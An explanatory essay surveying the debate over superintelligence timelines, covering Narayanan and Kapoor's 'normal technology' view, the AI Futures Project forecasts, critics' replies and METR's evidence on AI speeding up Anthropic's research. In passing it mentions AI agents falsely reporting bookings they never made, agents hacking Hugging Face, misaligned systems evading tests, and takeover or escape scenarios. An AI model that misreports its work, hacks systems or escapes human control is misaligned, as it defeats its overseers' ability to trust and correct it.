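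"AI as Normal Technology" illustrates what can go wrong with a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so its test results came partly from flagging cases that doctors already knew about.

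Regulation adds to the delay. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulators to respond when AI creates a new danger, as they did after the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when American share prices fell suddenly, probably partly because of automated trading. Regulators then introduced "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices move too sharply.

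"AI as Normal Technology" says only that the evidence is consistent with its view, and that more research would help. Most of the evidence comes from fields where mistakes harm people. It is less informative about research inside an AI company, where a failed experiment mainly wastes computing time. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect AI to take over this research first.

Caution also slows invention, because some knowledge comes only from use. Narayanan says in his slides that learning from the internet is over and AI now has to learn by doing. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse before any instrument shows it, and she may never have written down how. To teach a system such things, a developer needs access to real wards, but the hospital will grant it only when the system is already fairly reliable. The developer has to start with less dangerous tasks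 and earn access to more dangerous ones, as the makers of self-driving cars did over two decades.

Sometimes the missing knowledge does not exist yet. Clinical trials often need thousands of people and take 10–15 years. An AI system might design a promising drug in a day, but researchers would still have to wait for trial results to learn whether patients who took it lived longer. Narayanan uses this example to argue that the main obstacles to superintelligence lie outside the laboratory and that more computation cannot remove them.

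### Why they call superintelligence incoherent

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the single scale of intelligence on which writers on superintelligence often place animals, people and future AI systems. They argue that intelligence is not well defined across species, let alone measurable on one scale, and that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings.

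Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that human abilities should be judged with tools included. Modern people have almost the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have inherited more knowledge and better tools. Compared with people who lived before technology, they are in a sense already superintelligent. Since AI is one of their tools, it makes little sense to compare it with people working without their tools. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people working with its help.

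This conclusion is partly true by definition. In chess, as they admit, a person with a computer can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests. The pair is then as strong as the computer, even though the person contributes nothing. The same would be true in a world where people had nothing left to contribute to any task, so the conclusion can't rule out such a world. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a similar objection, using the example of Garry Kasparov. After losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, the world chess champion argued for two decades that a human and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone, but according to the essay, the human had become useless by around 2013.

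Much therefore depends on how many tasks are like chess, and Narayanan and Kapoor think few are. People lose at chess because they calculate slowly, but most work does not require fast calculation. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic systems for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole. In other tasks, chance limits how well anyone can do. Nobody will predict the exact weather a year ahead, for example, because tiny disturbances grow into large differences. Narayanan thinks people are already close to this kind of limit in a surprising number of tasks, including forecasting elections.

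The 2026 critique offers two counterexamples in which speed was not the obstacle. Accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins had stalled at about 40% before AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, reached about 90%. AI has also proved mathematical statements that people had worked on for years. Narayanan and Kapoor said only that such tasks were relatively few, so two examples do not refute their claim. But the examples show that people's slowness at calculation explains only some of the cases where AI can overtake them. By July 2026 Narayanan was using a different distinction, saying that AI was much better at tasks whose results can be verified than at other tasks. This distinction fits mathematics well and covers many more kinds of work than speed does.

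Their objection to a single scale of intelligence also doesn't rule out the usual definition of superintelligence, because we can compare AI with the best experts one task at a time without ranking minds overall. But their argument does show that the comparison must specify which tools the experts may use, since a surgeon with this year's AI is harder to outperform than a surgeon without it.

### Work as specification and supervision

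Narayanan and Kapoor predict that most human work will eventually consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling how it does it. They think the Industrial Revolution redefined work just as thoroughly. In his keynote, Narayanan compares future office workers to crane operators, whose job is to understand and control the machine that does the heavy lifting.

Narayanan's main example is software, where he divides the work into three layers. Engineers decide what to build, write and debug the code, and then deliver the software, which includes testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and understanding it well enough to take responsibility for it. AI is speeding up the middle layer, but he says that was only about a third of the work. If AI makes that third ten times faster and changes nothing else, the whole job takes 70% as long as before. Even instant coding would save only a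 third of the time. Narayanan thinks the other layers may be growing, because people want more code when it gets cheaper, and somebody has to decide what it should do and check that it works.

The calculation assumes that AI does not speed up the outer layers, but a system that could interview customers and test its own work would do so. Responsibility is harder to hand over to AI, because customers and courts want a person or company to answer for failures. But one person might answer for the work of a hundred AI agents, so we can't infer from this how many people would be needed.

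Radiology is another of their examples. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training as radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Employment in radiology has since grown. Narayanan notes in his Knight First Amendment Institute slides that this does not seem to be because radiologists beat AI at any identified capability, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

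Narayanan and Kapoor favour supervising AI systems with methods from other branches of engineering. Auditors can test a system before it goes into use, monitors can watch for unusual behaviour, and designers can give it access only to the data it needs and make its actions reversible. They think requiring a person to approve every action usually fails, because the supervisor starts approving everything without looking, or a competitor drops the check and works faster. A hospital might instead let an AI system schedule operations without approval but require a nurse's consent before it cancels one.

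### How their position developed

In May 2025, a month after the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AGI is not a milestone* that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. Narayanan still held this view in his 2026 keynote, where he rejected the idea of a race to AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, arguing that no single achievement would unlock AI's economic benefits.

After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, O'Reilly quoted Narayanan as saying that even recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, would follow the usual pattern of slow diffusion. He and Kapoor were more cautious in the footnote on self-improvement in their September guide. In June 2026 they applied their framework to software engineering, the profession that had adopted AI fastest, in the essay *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*.

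In the July keynote, Narayanan now said the framework was correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one that recursive self-improvement might cause. He also said he takes seriously the companies pursuing it.

This is a smaller concession than it sounds. The forecasters agree that AI would spread fairly normally if it never took over AI research, so their case depends on recursive self-improvement. But Narayanan went on to deny that it would have the consequences they expect. He argues that none of four things implies any of the others: AI that improves itself, AI that thinks like a human, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He even thinks existing models are already capable enough to transform the economy, though people might take a couple of decades to remove the obstacles to their use.

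He also points out that "recursive self-improvement" could mean very different things. An AI system might try thousands of small changes to its own design and keep the ones that work, which he considers a grander version of what automated tools have done for years. Or it might replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas contribute to AI. He thinks the weaker kind could arrive soon and might greatly improve speed and efficiency, because a program can measure those automatically, while creativity is much harder to test. He suspects that AI also lacks people's ability to improve how they think about a problem while working on it, though he stresses that this is only a hypothesis.

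The keynote narrows the disagreement about what to watch. The forecasters' growth law depends on more efficient software, so Narayanan has accepted that one part of the loop is possible. His doubts concern an ability close to what they call research taste. Evidence that AI had developed excellent taste would count heavily against his view, while the forecasters' view would be weakened if AI's progress there had stalled.

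The two sides still disagree sharply about what would happen next. Even if AI developed such taste, Narayanan would expect clinical trials, regulation and slow-moving organisations to hold back its effects. His condition also makes the framework harder to test before a discontinuity, because both sides expect AI to spread at a fairly ordinary pace until then.

Narayanan also talked about superintelligence differently in his 2026 keynote. The original essay found no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people who use it. In the keynote, he described a race between people working with AI and AI systems acting alone, and said he thought people could make sure they won. This is a more modest claim, because it allows that people could lose.

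### Could AI do the work of adapting?

The most serious objection to the framework is that AI might carry out the slow stages itself. An AI system might redesign an office by studying how the staff work, connecting itself to their old software, writing new procedures and teaching people to use them. It could also help entrepreneurs start new firms that have no old procedures to change. If AI became good at all this, adaptation would speed up as models improved, and the history of electricity would be a poor guide because electric motors could not redesign factories.

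Software provides some early evidence. In 2019 the computer scientist Richard Sutton described a "bitter lesson" of AI research: general methods backed by more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human expertise. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this for methods but wrote that it had never been close to true for products. A social media company's recommendation system, for example, may need around a million lines of ordinary code besides the AI model. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that events have already refuted them, since AI now writes much of such code, including about 90% of the code of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. This is good evidence that AI can shorten the second stage, but weaker evidence about the fourth, which takes up most of the decades in Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast.

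Narayanan argues that no laboratory can remove the remaining barriers with its next model. A law that forbids an AI system to prescribe drugs stays in force until legislators change it, however capable the system is. Professions have to share their unwritten knowledge, and companies have to decide who is responsible for mistakes. These are good reasons to expect delay in medicine and law. They are weaker in fields with few rules, where a new firm that relies on AI could take customers from an older one without waiting for it to adapt.

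He also argues that people should refuse to let AI own and run companies. He thinks a future in which AI hires and fires people would be dystopian even if the systems did exactly what their makers intended, and he wants governments to prevent it. This may be wise, but it is a recommendation, and competition could push firms to hand over control anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be commercially worthwhile. That argument weakens as AI becomes more reliable. If agents became dependable enough to work unsupervised, keeping people in charge would begin to cost firms money, and Narayanan and Kapoor would have to rely on law and politics to preserve human control.

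## Views between the two, and what both sides accept

In July 2025 Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor spent two days at a workshop trying to find something about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised that they couldn't. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who was also there, later drafted a statement of what the two camps had in common. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Narayanan helped revise it, and Asterisk published it that November.

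### Agreement about the next few years

Both camps accept that AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds strong AGI, which their statement calls "humans in the cloud". Before then, people who lose a task to AI can probably switch to another. When AI takes over part of the research at AI companies, the remaining parts limit the overall pace, so progress speeds up but not dramatically.

Narayanan and Kapoor agreed in return that the world would not be normal at all if a company built strong AGI and deployed it within the next decade. Such a system would learn new tasks better than people do, so displaced workers could no longer count on finding other work. Narayanan and Kapoor would take this as a sign that their framework had failed or was no longer useful. They don't expect it, because they think nobody can create strong AGI in a laboratory, for example by making language models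 larger. They think the system would have to learn from the real world, which would limit the pace of its development.

This is one of the clearest conditions they have given for being wrong, but it may be hard to apply. They regard AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, so they could say that a system that passed every laboratory test was not AGI because it could not yet cope with a real office.

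By November 2025 the forecasters' median dates for strong AGI were two to four years later than when they published *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. All five men thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the three forecasters agreed "only barely".

They also thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would beat the best human experts on every benchmark that the leading companies had cited for their 2025 models. Yet none of them would have been very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A travel agent might choose an inconvenient flight time but wouldn't book a flight to London by accident. An AI system might get stuck on the website, book nothing and then falsely report that it had booked the flight. The forecasters think developers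 will eventually fix such flaws, plausibly within five years and probably within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take much longer.

One of their shared predictions already looks doubtful. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Zvi's blog post *The Three AI Pills* reports that by August 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball considered it settled that AI could make mathematical breakthroughs on its own. Mathematics may be a special case, because a proof can be checked without an experiment, but the prediction made no exception for it.

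Because the two sides agree on so much about the near future, their larger dispute is harder to settle. Both views are consistent with a year in which test scores rise sharply and most offices hardly change. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think some benchmarks, including RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, are important evidence of how close companies are to automating their own research, but Narayanan and Kapoor are as wary of these as they are of the bar exam. The two sides said they were working together on measurements that would distinguish the two futures before either arrived.

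### Agreement about precautions

Both sides agree that alignment, the problem of training AI systems to act in line with human values and expectations, is still unsolved. They expect AI to remain misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests don't detect. They would therefore treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give one enough power to cause a catastrophe. For example, they think current AI should not control data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions on its own.

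Both sides want developers of the most advanced systems to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors to examine the systems during and after training. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers, and for outside researchers to be able to study safety without legal risk. They want governments to hire people who can follow the technology, and they think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy. Wider use brings immediate benefits, shows people where AI fails, and can help defenders prepare for AI-enabled attacks.

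They disagree about how long these precautions would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor think controls outside the AI system will help manage it even if alignment remains imperfect. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland agree about weaker systems but expect such controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. They also think it may eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AI, once somebody has rigorously shown that it is safe. In *AI 2040* this happens in 2040.

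Both camps want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improving AI would cause one, but they agree that rapid, secret progress would be dangerous and that the public should quickly learn about new capabilities and safety incidents. A government could act on this advice without deciding which camp was right.

### Ngo on the gap between scores and effects

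In a critique published alongside *AI 2040* in July 2026, the AI researcher Richard Ngo agrees that AI's capabilities have grown extremely fast by most measures, but he doubts that they will turn into power as suddenly as the forecasters expect. Ngo consulted part-time for the AI Futures Project, which paid him to write the critique. He warned readers not to treat him as fully unbiased, but added that the group had not reviewed the text.

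Ngo imagines showing people 10 or 20 years ago the test scores of today's AI and asking them to describe the world that contains it. He thinks they would have described a transformed world, in which AI had great political power, had made far-reaching scientific breakthroughs or had at least wiped out much white-collar work. He says none of this has happened, and that the effects have been underwhelming apart from the AI companies' revenues. Anyone who predicts a sudden leap in AI's power should therefore explain why the next decade won't bring a similar gap between test scores and effects.

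Ngo's own median forecast is that the AI industry will gain power gradually, and that in 10 to 20 years control over AI will be about as important in world politics as control over the American or Chinese military is today. He calls this extremely rapid by historical standards, but it is still far from the endings of *AI 2027*. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that in those endings superintelligence causes either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

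Ngo is not sure what causes the gap. One of his three possible explanations is that large neural networks rely more on memory than people do. They perform well on tasks that resemble their training data, which makes them look better at unfamiliar tasks than they are. Another is an economic explanation, that weak links in the process of putting AI to use limit its effects.

Ngo favours the explanation that capable minds often fail to build on one another's work. He points to psychology, where the researchers are clever, hard-working people who passed difficult exams. In his view, their work over the past few decades has not added up to a robust understanding of the mind, and many published findings failed when other researchers repeated the experiments. History also has long periods in which many clever people made little technological progress. Ngo suspects that cooperation looks easier than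 it is because evolution selected humans so strongly for it, and AI often struggles with things that people do effortlessly.

These explanations have different consequences for the forecast of superintelligence in 2030. If memorisation is the explanation, AI is less capable than its scores suggest, and an automated coder may be further away. If the explanation is weak links in the economy, AI companies could still automate their research on schedule, and only the effects elsewhere would be late. A failure to cooperate would undermine the forecast of an intelligence explosion, which requires huge numbers of AI researchers to build on one another's discoveries. The comparison with psychology may be misleading, however, because an AI company can train a model with a new method and measure whether it is better, while psychologists may argue for years about whether a theory is true.

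In a podcast episode recorded on 3 July, Wiblin (2026) also counts the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Researchers have tried to measure it by having AI manage simulated vending machines, organise live events, and run a real café and shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Wiblin calls these experiments odd but says they are the best attempts so far.

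### The replies to Ngo

Kokotajlo told Ngo that he was sympathetic to his criticisms, except for the charge that *AI 2040* had accepted a sharp takeoff "too uncritically". He pointed to his record of public predictions, which goes back to his 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*. That forecast overestimated some effects of AI, most notably persuasion. But AI companies' revenue had grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted, and AI had added more to economic growth than either forecast predicted. He also argued that using AI to speed up AI research is itself a real-world effect, and probably the most important one.

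This last reply shows that the size of the gap depends heavily on which effects one counts. A forecaster who cares most about research inside AI companies would already see large effects. Ngo was asking about politics, science and office work, where he thinks people would have expected changes that faster AI research has not yet brought.

Another participant in the discussion denied that there was much of a gap. If people in the past had learned that AI would complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by mid-2026, this participant argued, they would have predicted something like the AI companies' current revenue from coding, which the participant put at about $100 billion, and not political power for AI. Exams in mathematics and general knowledge misled people because nobody realised how easily a fairly narrow system could pass them. The response was that these systems are not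 narrow by the standards of ten or twenty years ago. People failed to imagine AI that could do so much and still be far from taking over the world, and they could make the same mistake about the next decade.

One reader suggested instead that AI had done little harm because it had turned out to be better aligned than people expected. This can't explain the missing benefits. The harm has also become harder to dismiss since OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

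In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi concedes that slow diffusion is probably the strongest critique of the scenario's economic forecasts, which he finds overly optimistic but not crazy. He still thinks that *AI 2040*'s recommendations would hold if the economy grew much more slowly, and that diffusion would not remain an obstacle for long with sufficiently advanced AI. A reader who deploys AI in companies questioned how long that might be, since someone has to settle questions of liability, win customers' trust and learn what experienced staff have never written down. In the reader's experience, more capable models had increased the demand for people to do this work. That experience is with AI that still needs people to install it, so it doesn't show whether later systems could do the work themselves.

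### Lee on intelligence and power

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, thinks superhuman AI is plausible and that progress over the next decade will be fast enough for people to take it seriously now. But he finds *AI 2040* so implausible that he struggled to know where to start, as Zvi reports. Lee sees a wide gap between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people, like himself, who don't. Each side finds the other's intuition so baffling that it can hardly believe the other is serious.

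Lee had given his reasons earlier in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They say developers cannot reliably make AI safe because they train AI systems without understanding what develops inside, and because some things are too complex to predict however clever one is. Lee agrees, but he thinks a superintelligence must face the same limit on prediction when it tries to design new forms of life, win a war or swing an election. It would have to test its ideas in the world, which is slow, and the results would often surprise it.

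Yudkowsky and Soares often compare conflict between people and AI to chess. Lee considers this a poor model because chess players see the whole board and start with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. Governments and large companies would start with far greater resources than a rogue AI. He notes that the physicists who helped build the atomic bomb did not take power from Roosevelt or Churchill, because only a government could enrich the uranium.

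Lee also argues that people facing a rogue AI could ask another AI for advice, just as a person can avoid losing to a chess program by running a copy of it and playing the moves it recommends. He expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly cleverer than the best humans, with competitors close behind. The question for him is therefore whether the best AI will become much smarter than people helped by the second-best AI.

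The arguments from complexity are convincing against anyone who expects a superintelligence to foresee everything. But to gain power, an AI system would only have to outdo its human opponents, who also have to act without knowing what will happen. The physicists are an imperfect comparison too, since they were few and couldn't copy themselves, while a company can run many copies of an AI system.

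The argument about advisers depends on how fast the leading system improves. Lee expects competitors to match it within a few months. In the calculation behind *AI 2027*, AI speeds up research 25-fold before the takeoff is halfway through, and at that speed a three-month lead would equal more than six years of research at the human pace. Lee writes that he might find a takeover plausible if an AI system could master the secrets of DNA in a week. The argument also requires the adviser to act in the user's interest, and both camps in the joint statement expect AI systems to remain misaligned in ways that tests often miss.

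Zvi thinks superintelligence would do almost everything better than people and would look nearly all-powerful to an unaided human, but does not claim it would be omnipotent. Lee, however, is imagining people who have AI of their own, so they disagree partly about how much that AI would help.

### Doubts about economics and about the technical route

James Pethokoukis, who writes the pro-growth newsletter *Faster, Please!*, argues in *Superintelligence soon* (2026) that the economic case in *AI 2040* is weak even for readers who accept its technological one. This makes him doubt both the world it describes and the policies that follow. He borrows the courtroom principle that a jury may disregard everything a witness says if she lies about one important fact. Similarly, he argues, readers can reasonably treat a whole scenario as absurd if one of its key premises is plainly absurd.

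This rule is too strict for a long scenario, because a false premise undermines only the conclusions that depend on it. If the economy grew at a tenth of the rate in *AI 2040*, the scenario would be wrong about jobs and incomes, but a superintelligence could still escape human control. A false premise about how AI comes to automate research would be much more damaging.

Pethokoukis had also long doubted that governments would do much to delay AI. His reasons included political polarisation, competition with China and what he had seen of attempts to regulate social media. By August he thought that fear of self-improving AI might lead to a slowdown, though he still favoured continued progress (Pethokoukis, 2026, *FP! Week In Review #43*).

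Other critics doubt that today's methods can produce human-level AI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that large language models are the wrong route to it and that AI needs to learn how the physical world works. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks are too unreliable in unfamiliar situations and need to be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he called the scenario vivid and compared its flourishes to those of a thriller.

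LeCun and Marcus would be wrong if a language model did what they think it cannot. Even if they are right about language models, researchers could still build superintelligence within a few years by finding a better method. Their argument is therefore stronger against a forecast that extends the progress of current systems to 2030 than against the possibility of superintelligence by 2040.

People who doubt only the speed of AI's effects would not have to change their minds if a better model came out. For example, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post on the Conversable Economist blog, accepts that AI may advance rapidly and cause major changes, but predicts that total economic growth will respond slowly, partly because organisations and politics can hold it back. Narayanan and Kapoor reason similarly.

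Ramez Naam, a technology writer, has a more specific doubt about whether AI can accelerate its own development. He thinks steeply diminishing returns make an explosion driven by software alone improbable, though he told critics that evidence of a fast takeoff could help change his mind. Zvi replies that such models already exist, and that the takeoff in *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* does not rely on software alone.

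Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says he would side with *AI 2040*'s critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to its authors if he were confident that superintelligence would arrive by default in 2030. He says he has no idea which of these is true, or whether the truth is something else.

Four of these views include an answer on capability, on the speed of AI's effects and on who would hold power.

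| View | Capability | Speed of effects | Who holds power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, default path | Superintelligence in 2030 | Radical change soon afterwards | AI itself, or the few people who control it |
| Ngo | Very rapid progress on tests, but no sharp takeoff in his median forecast | Gradual, though very fast by historical standards | The AI industry gains power over 10–20 years |
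| Lee | Superhuman AI is plausible, at an uncertain date | Limited by experiments and resources | Existing institutions, with AI as a tool |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Continued progress, but people still outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years | Decades | People and institutions |

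## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI now helps people build better AI. Faster chips and better programming tools also did this in earlier decades without causing runaway progress, so this alone is weak evidence for superintelligence by 2030. That forecast depends on AI taking over most of the research inside an AI company, and it becomes much more plausible if each improvement speeds up research enough that the next one comes sooner.

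### How long a task AI can complete

METR's time horizons are the forecasters' main reason for expecting an automated coder soon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. METR has a model attempt the tasks several times, then fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

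| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (test) | at least 16 hours |

METR measured all six values. The first four come from the series that METR (2026) revised in January, and METR added the last two later. In the January series, the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Growing from 16 hours to a working month, or about 167 hours, would take ten months at the faster rate and 22 months at the slower one.

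In March 2026, METR corrected its calculations, lowering its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. At the faster rate, AI progress makes up that difference in about a month. A bigger problem is that METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If horizons kept doubling every four months after the test of Mythos Preview, they would have passed 60 hours by November 2026, but METR could not have confirmed this with those tasks.

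We also can't tell from time horizons why AI is improving. Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including METR's. But the acceleration seemed to come from reasoning (or "thinking") models. A new method can accelerate progress even if AI did nothing to discover it.

### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its software in May. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. Each engineer added about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024.

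Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, concluded from an eightfold increase in code that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output (Kwa, 2026). Some of his colleagues disagree. His conclusion assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful because a programmer who no longer types every line has less reason to keep the code short.

In September Anthropic published a broader measure, its R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, according to ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even if those ratings are accurate, they don't show how much faster research is going. If the work Claude led took no time and nothing else changed, the remaining 74% would take as long as before, and research would go only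 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with the work it doesn't lead, so the true speed-up could be higher.

In September OpenAI announced that it had reached a milestone by building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist was also warning of growing dangers and hoping that the industry would slow down.

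The largest estimates come from staff surveys. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report found that an earlier survey of this kind provided little evidence, because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR's research had also shown that people are bad at estimating productivity gains from AI.

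Anthropic has one result that bears directly on research taste, from a comparison of Claude and human researchers at making decisions in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. This is a sign of progress in the ability Narayanan doubts AI will acquire, but a system can make good decisions within a project without knowing which projects are worth starting.

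The companies produced all these figures themselves, from records that outsiders mostly can't examine. They also have an interest in the answer, since investors may reward a company that seems to be automating its own research.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had clearly sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report. There it estimated that the pace had risen just under twofold and considered this more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from one of its main indicators that the pace had risen 1.97-fold.

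The threshold matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

On 5 November METR published a fuller investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, conducted about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

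METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure close to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic's scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

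METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's speedup. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be only about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution. Anthropic still used AI mostly for assistance. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported.

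This is the best evidence so far that AI is substantially accelerating AI research, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. This is a reasonable concern, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of how much of the speed-up came from AI, which is the point in dispute.

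The index may also exaggerate the improvement because it consists of tasks that are easy to check and because progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4-fold. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that the company may tailor its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

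Employees who used the best internal model told METR that it made them about twelve times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right about their own tasks, the company as a whole was moving only about twice as fast. A programmer who finishes a week's coding in an afternoon may still have to wait for an experiment to run or a colleague to decide what to do next.

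### Research on real tasks

Two months earlier, Ramez Naam was much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he argued that AI could automate only short pieces of OpenAI's research, and that overall progress showed no sign yet of speeding up. He estimated that the feedback from better AI to faster research would have to be 5–10 times as strong to sustain itself.

Naam returned to the subject in November in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, with new figures on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. He reported that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and a program often can't score the results. Naam's finding is consistent with OpenAI's own September figures, which show that people had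 to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, 2026).

A company's everyday work is hard to use for measuring a trend because, as its agents improve, staff are likely to give them harder tasks of the same length. The agents' success rate can therefore stay flat while their ability rises. METR's fixed collection of tasks avoids this problem, but only by leaving out most of the messiness of everyday work.

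Naam's findings don't directly contradict METR's. METR studied only Anthropic, while Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. They also measured different things. An assistant that handles thousands of short tasks can double a company's pace even if it can't run a long project, which an automated coder would have to do. The apparent dispute over whether progress has accelerated also comes partly from the choice of models. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looks only at released models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The case for a continuing acceleration depends on models that Anthropic has not released.

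In a separate test in July 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave whole research projects to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The projects used the questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have read the answers in their training data. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly.

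The result supports the view that agents' engineering is ahead of their research taste, but two projects are too few to show how often agents would succeed. Reviewers at leading conferences reject most human work too. The judges had answered the same questions themselves, so they were well informed but may have favored their own approach. Both companies have since built stronger models. An AI company also doesn't need every project to succeed if it can run hundreds and keep the few that measurably improve its models.

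The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research may soon change as suddenly as mathematics did. He argues, in a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, that both fields reward extraordinary persistence in solving easy problems. The comparison works well for tasks such as making a program run faster on a chip, because a computer can check each attempt in minutes. Testing a new way to train a large model may take thousands of chips for weeks, so the comparison is weaker there.

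### Is the feedback strong enough?

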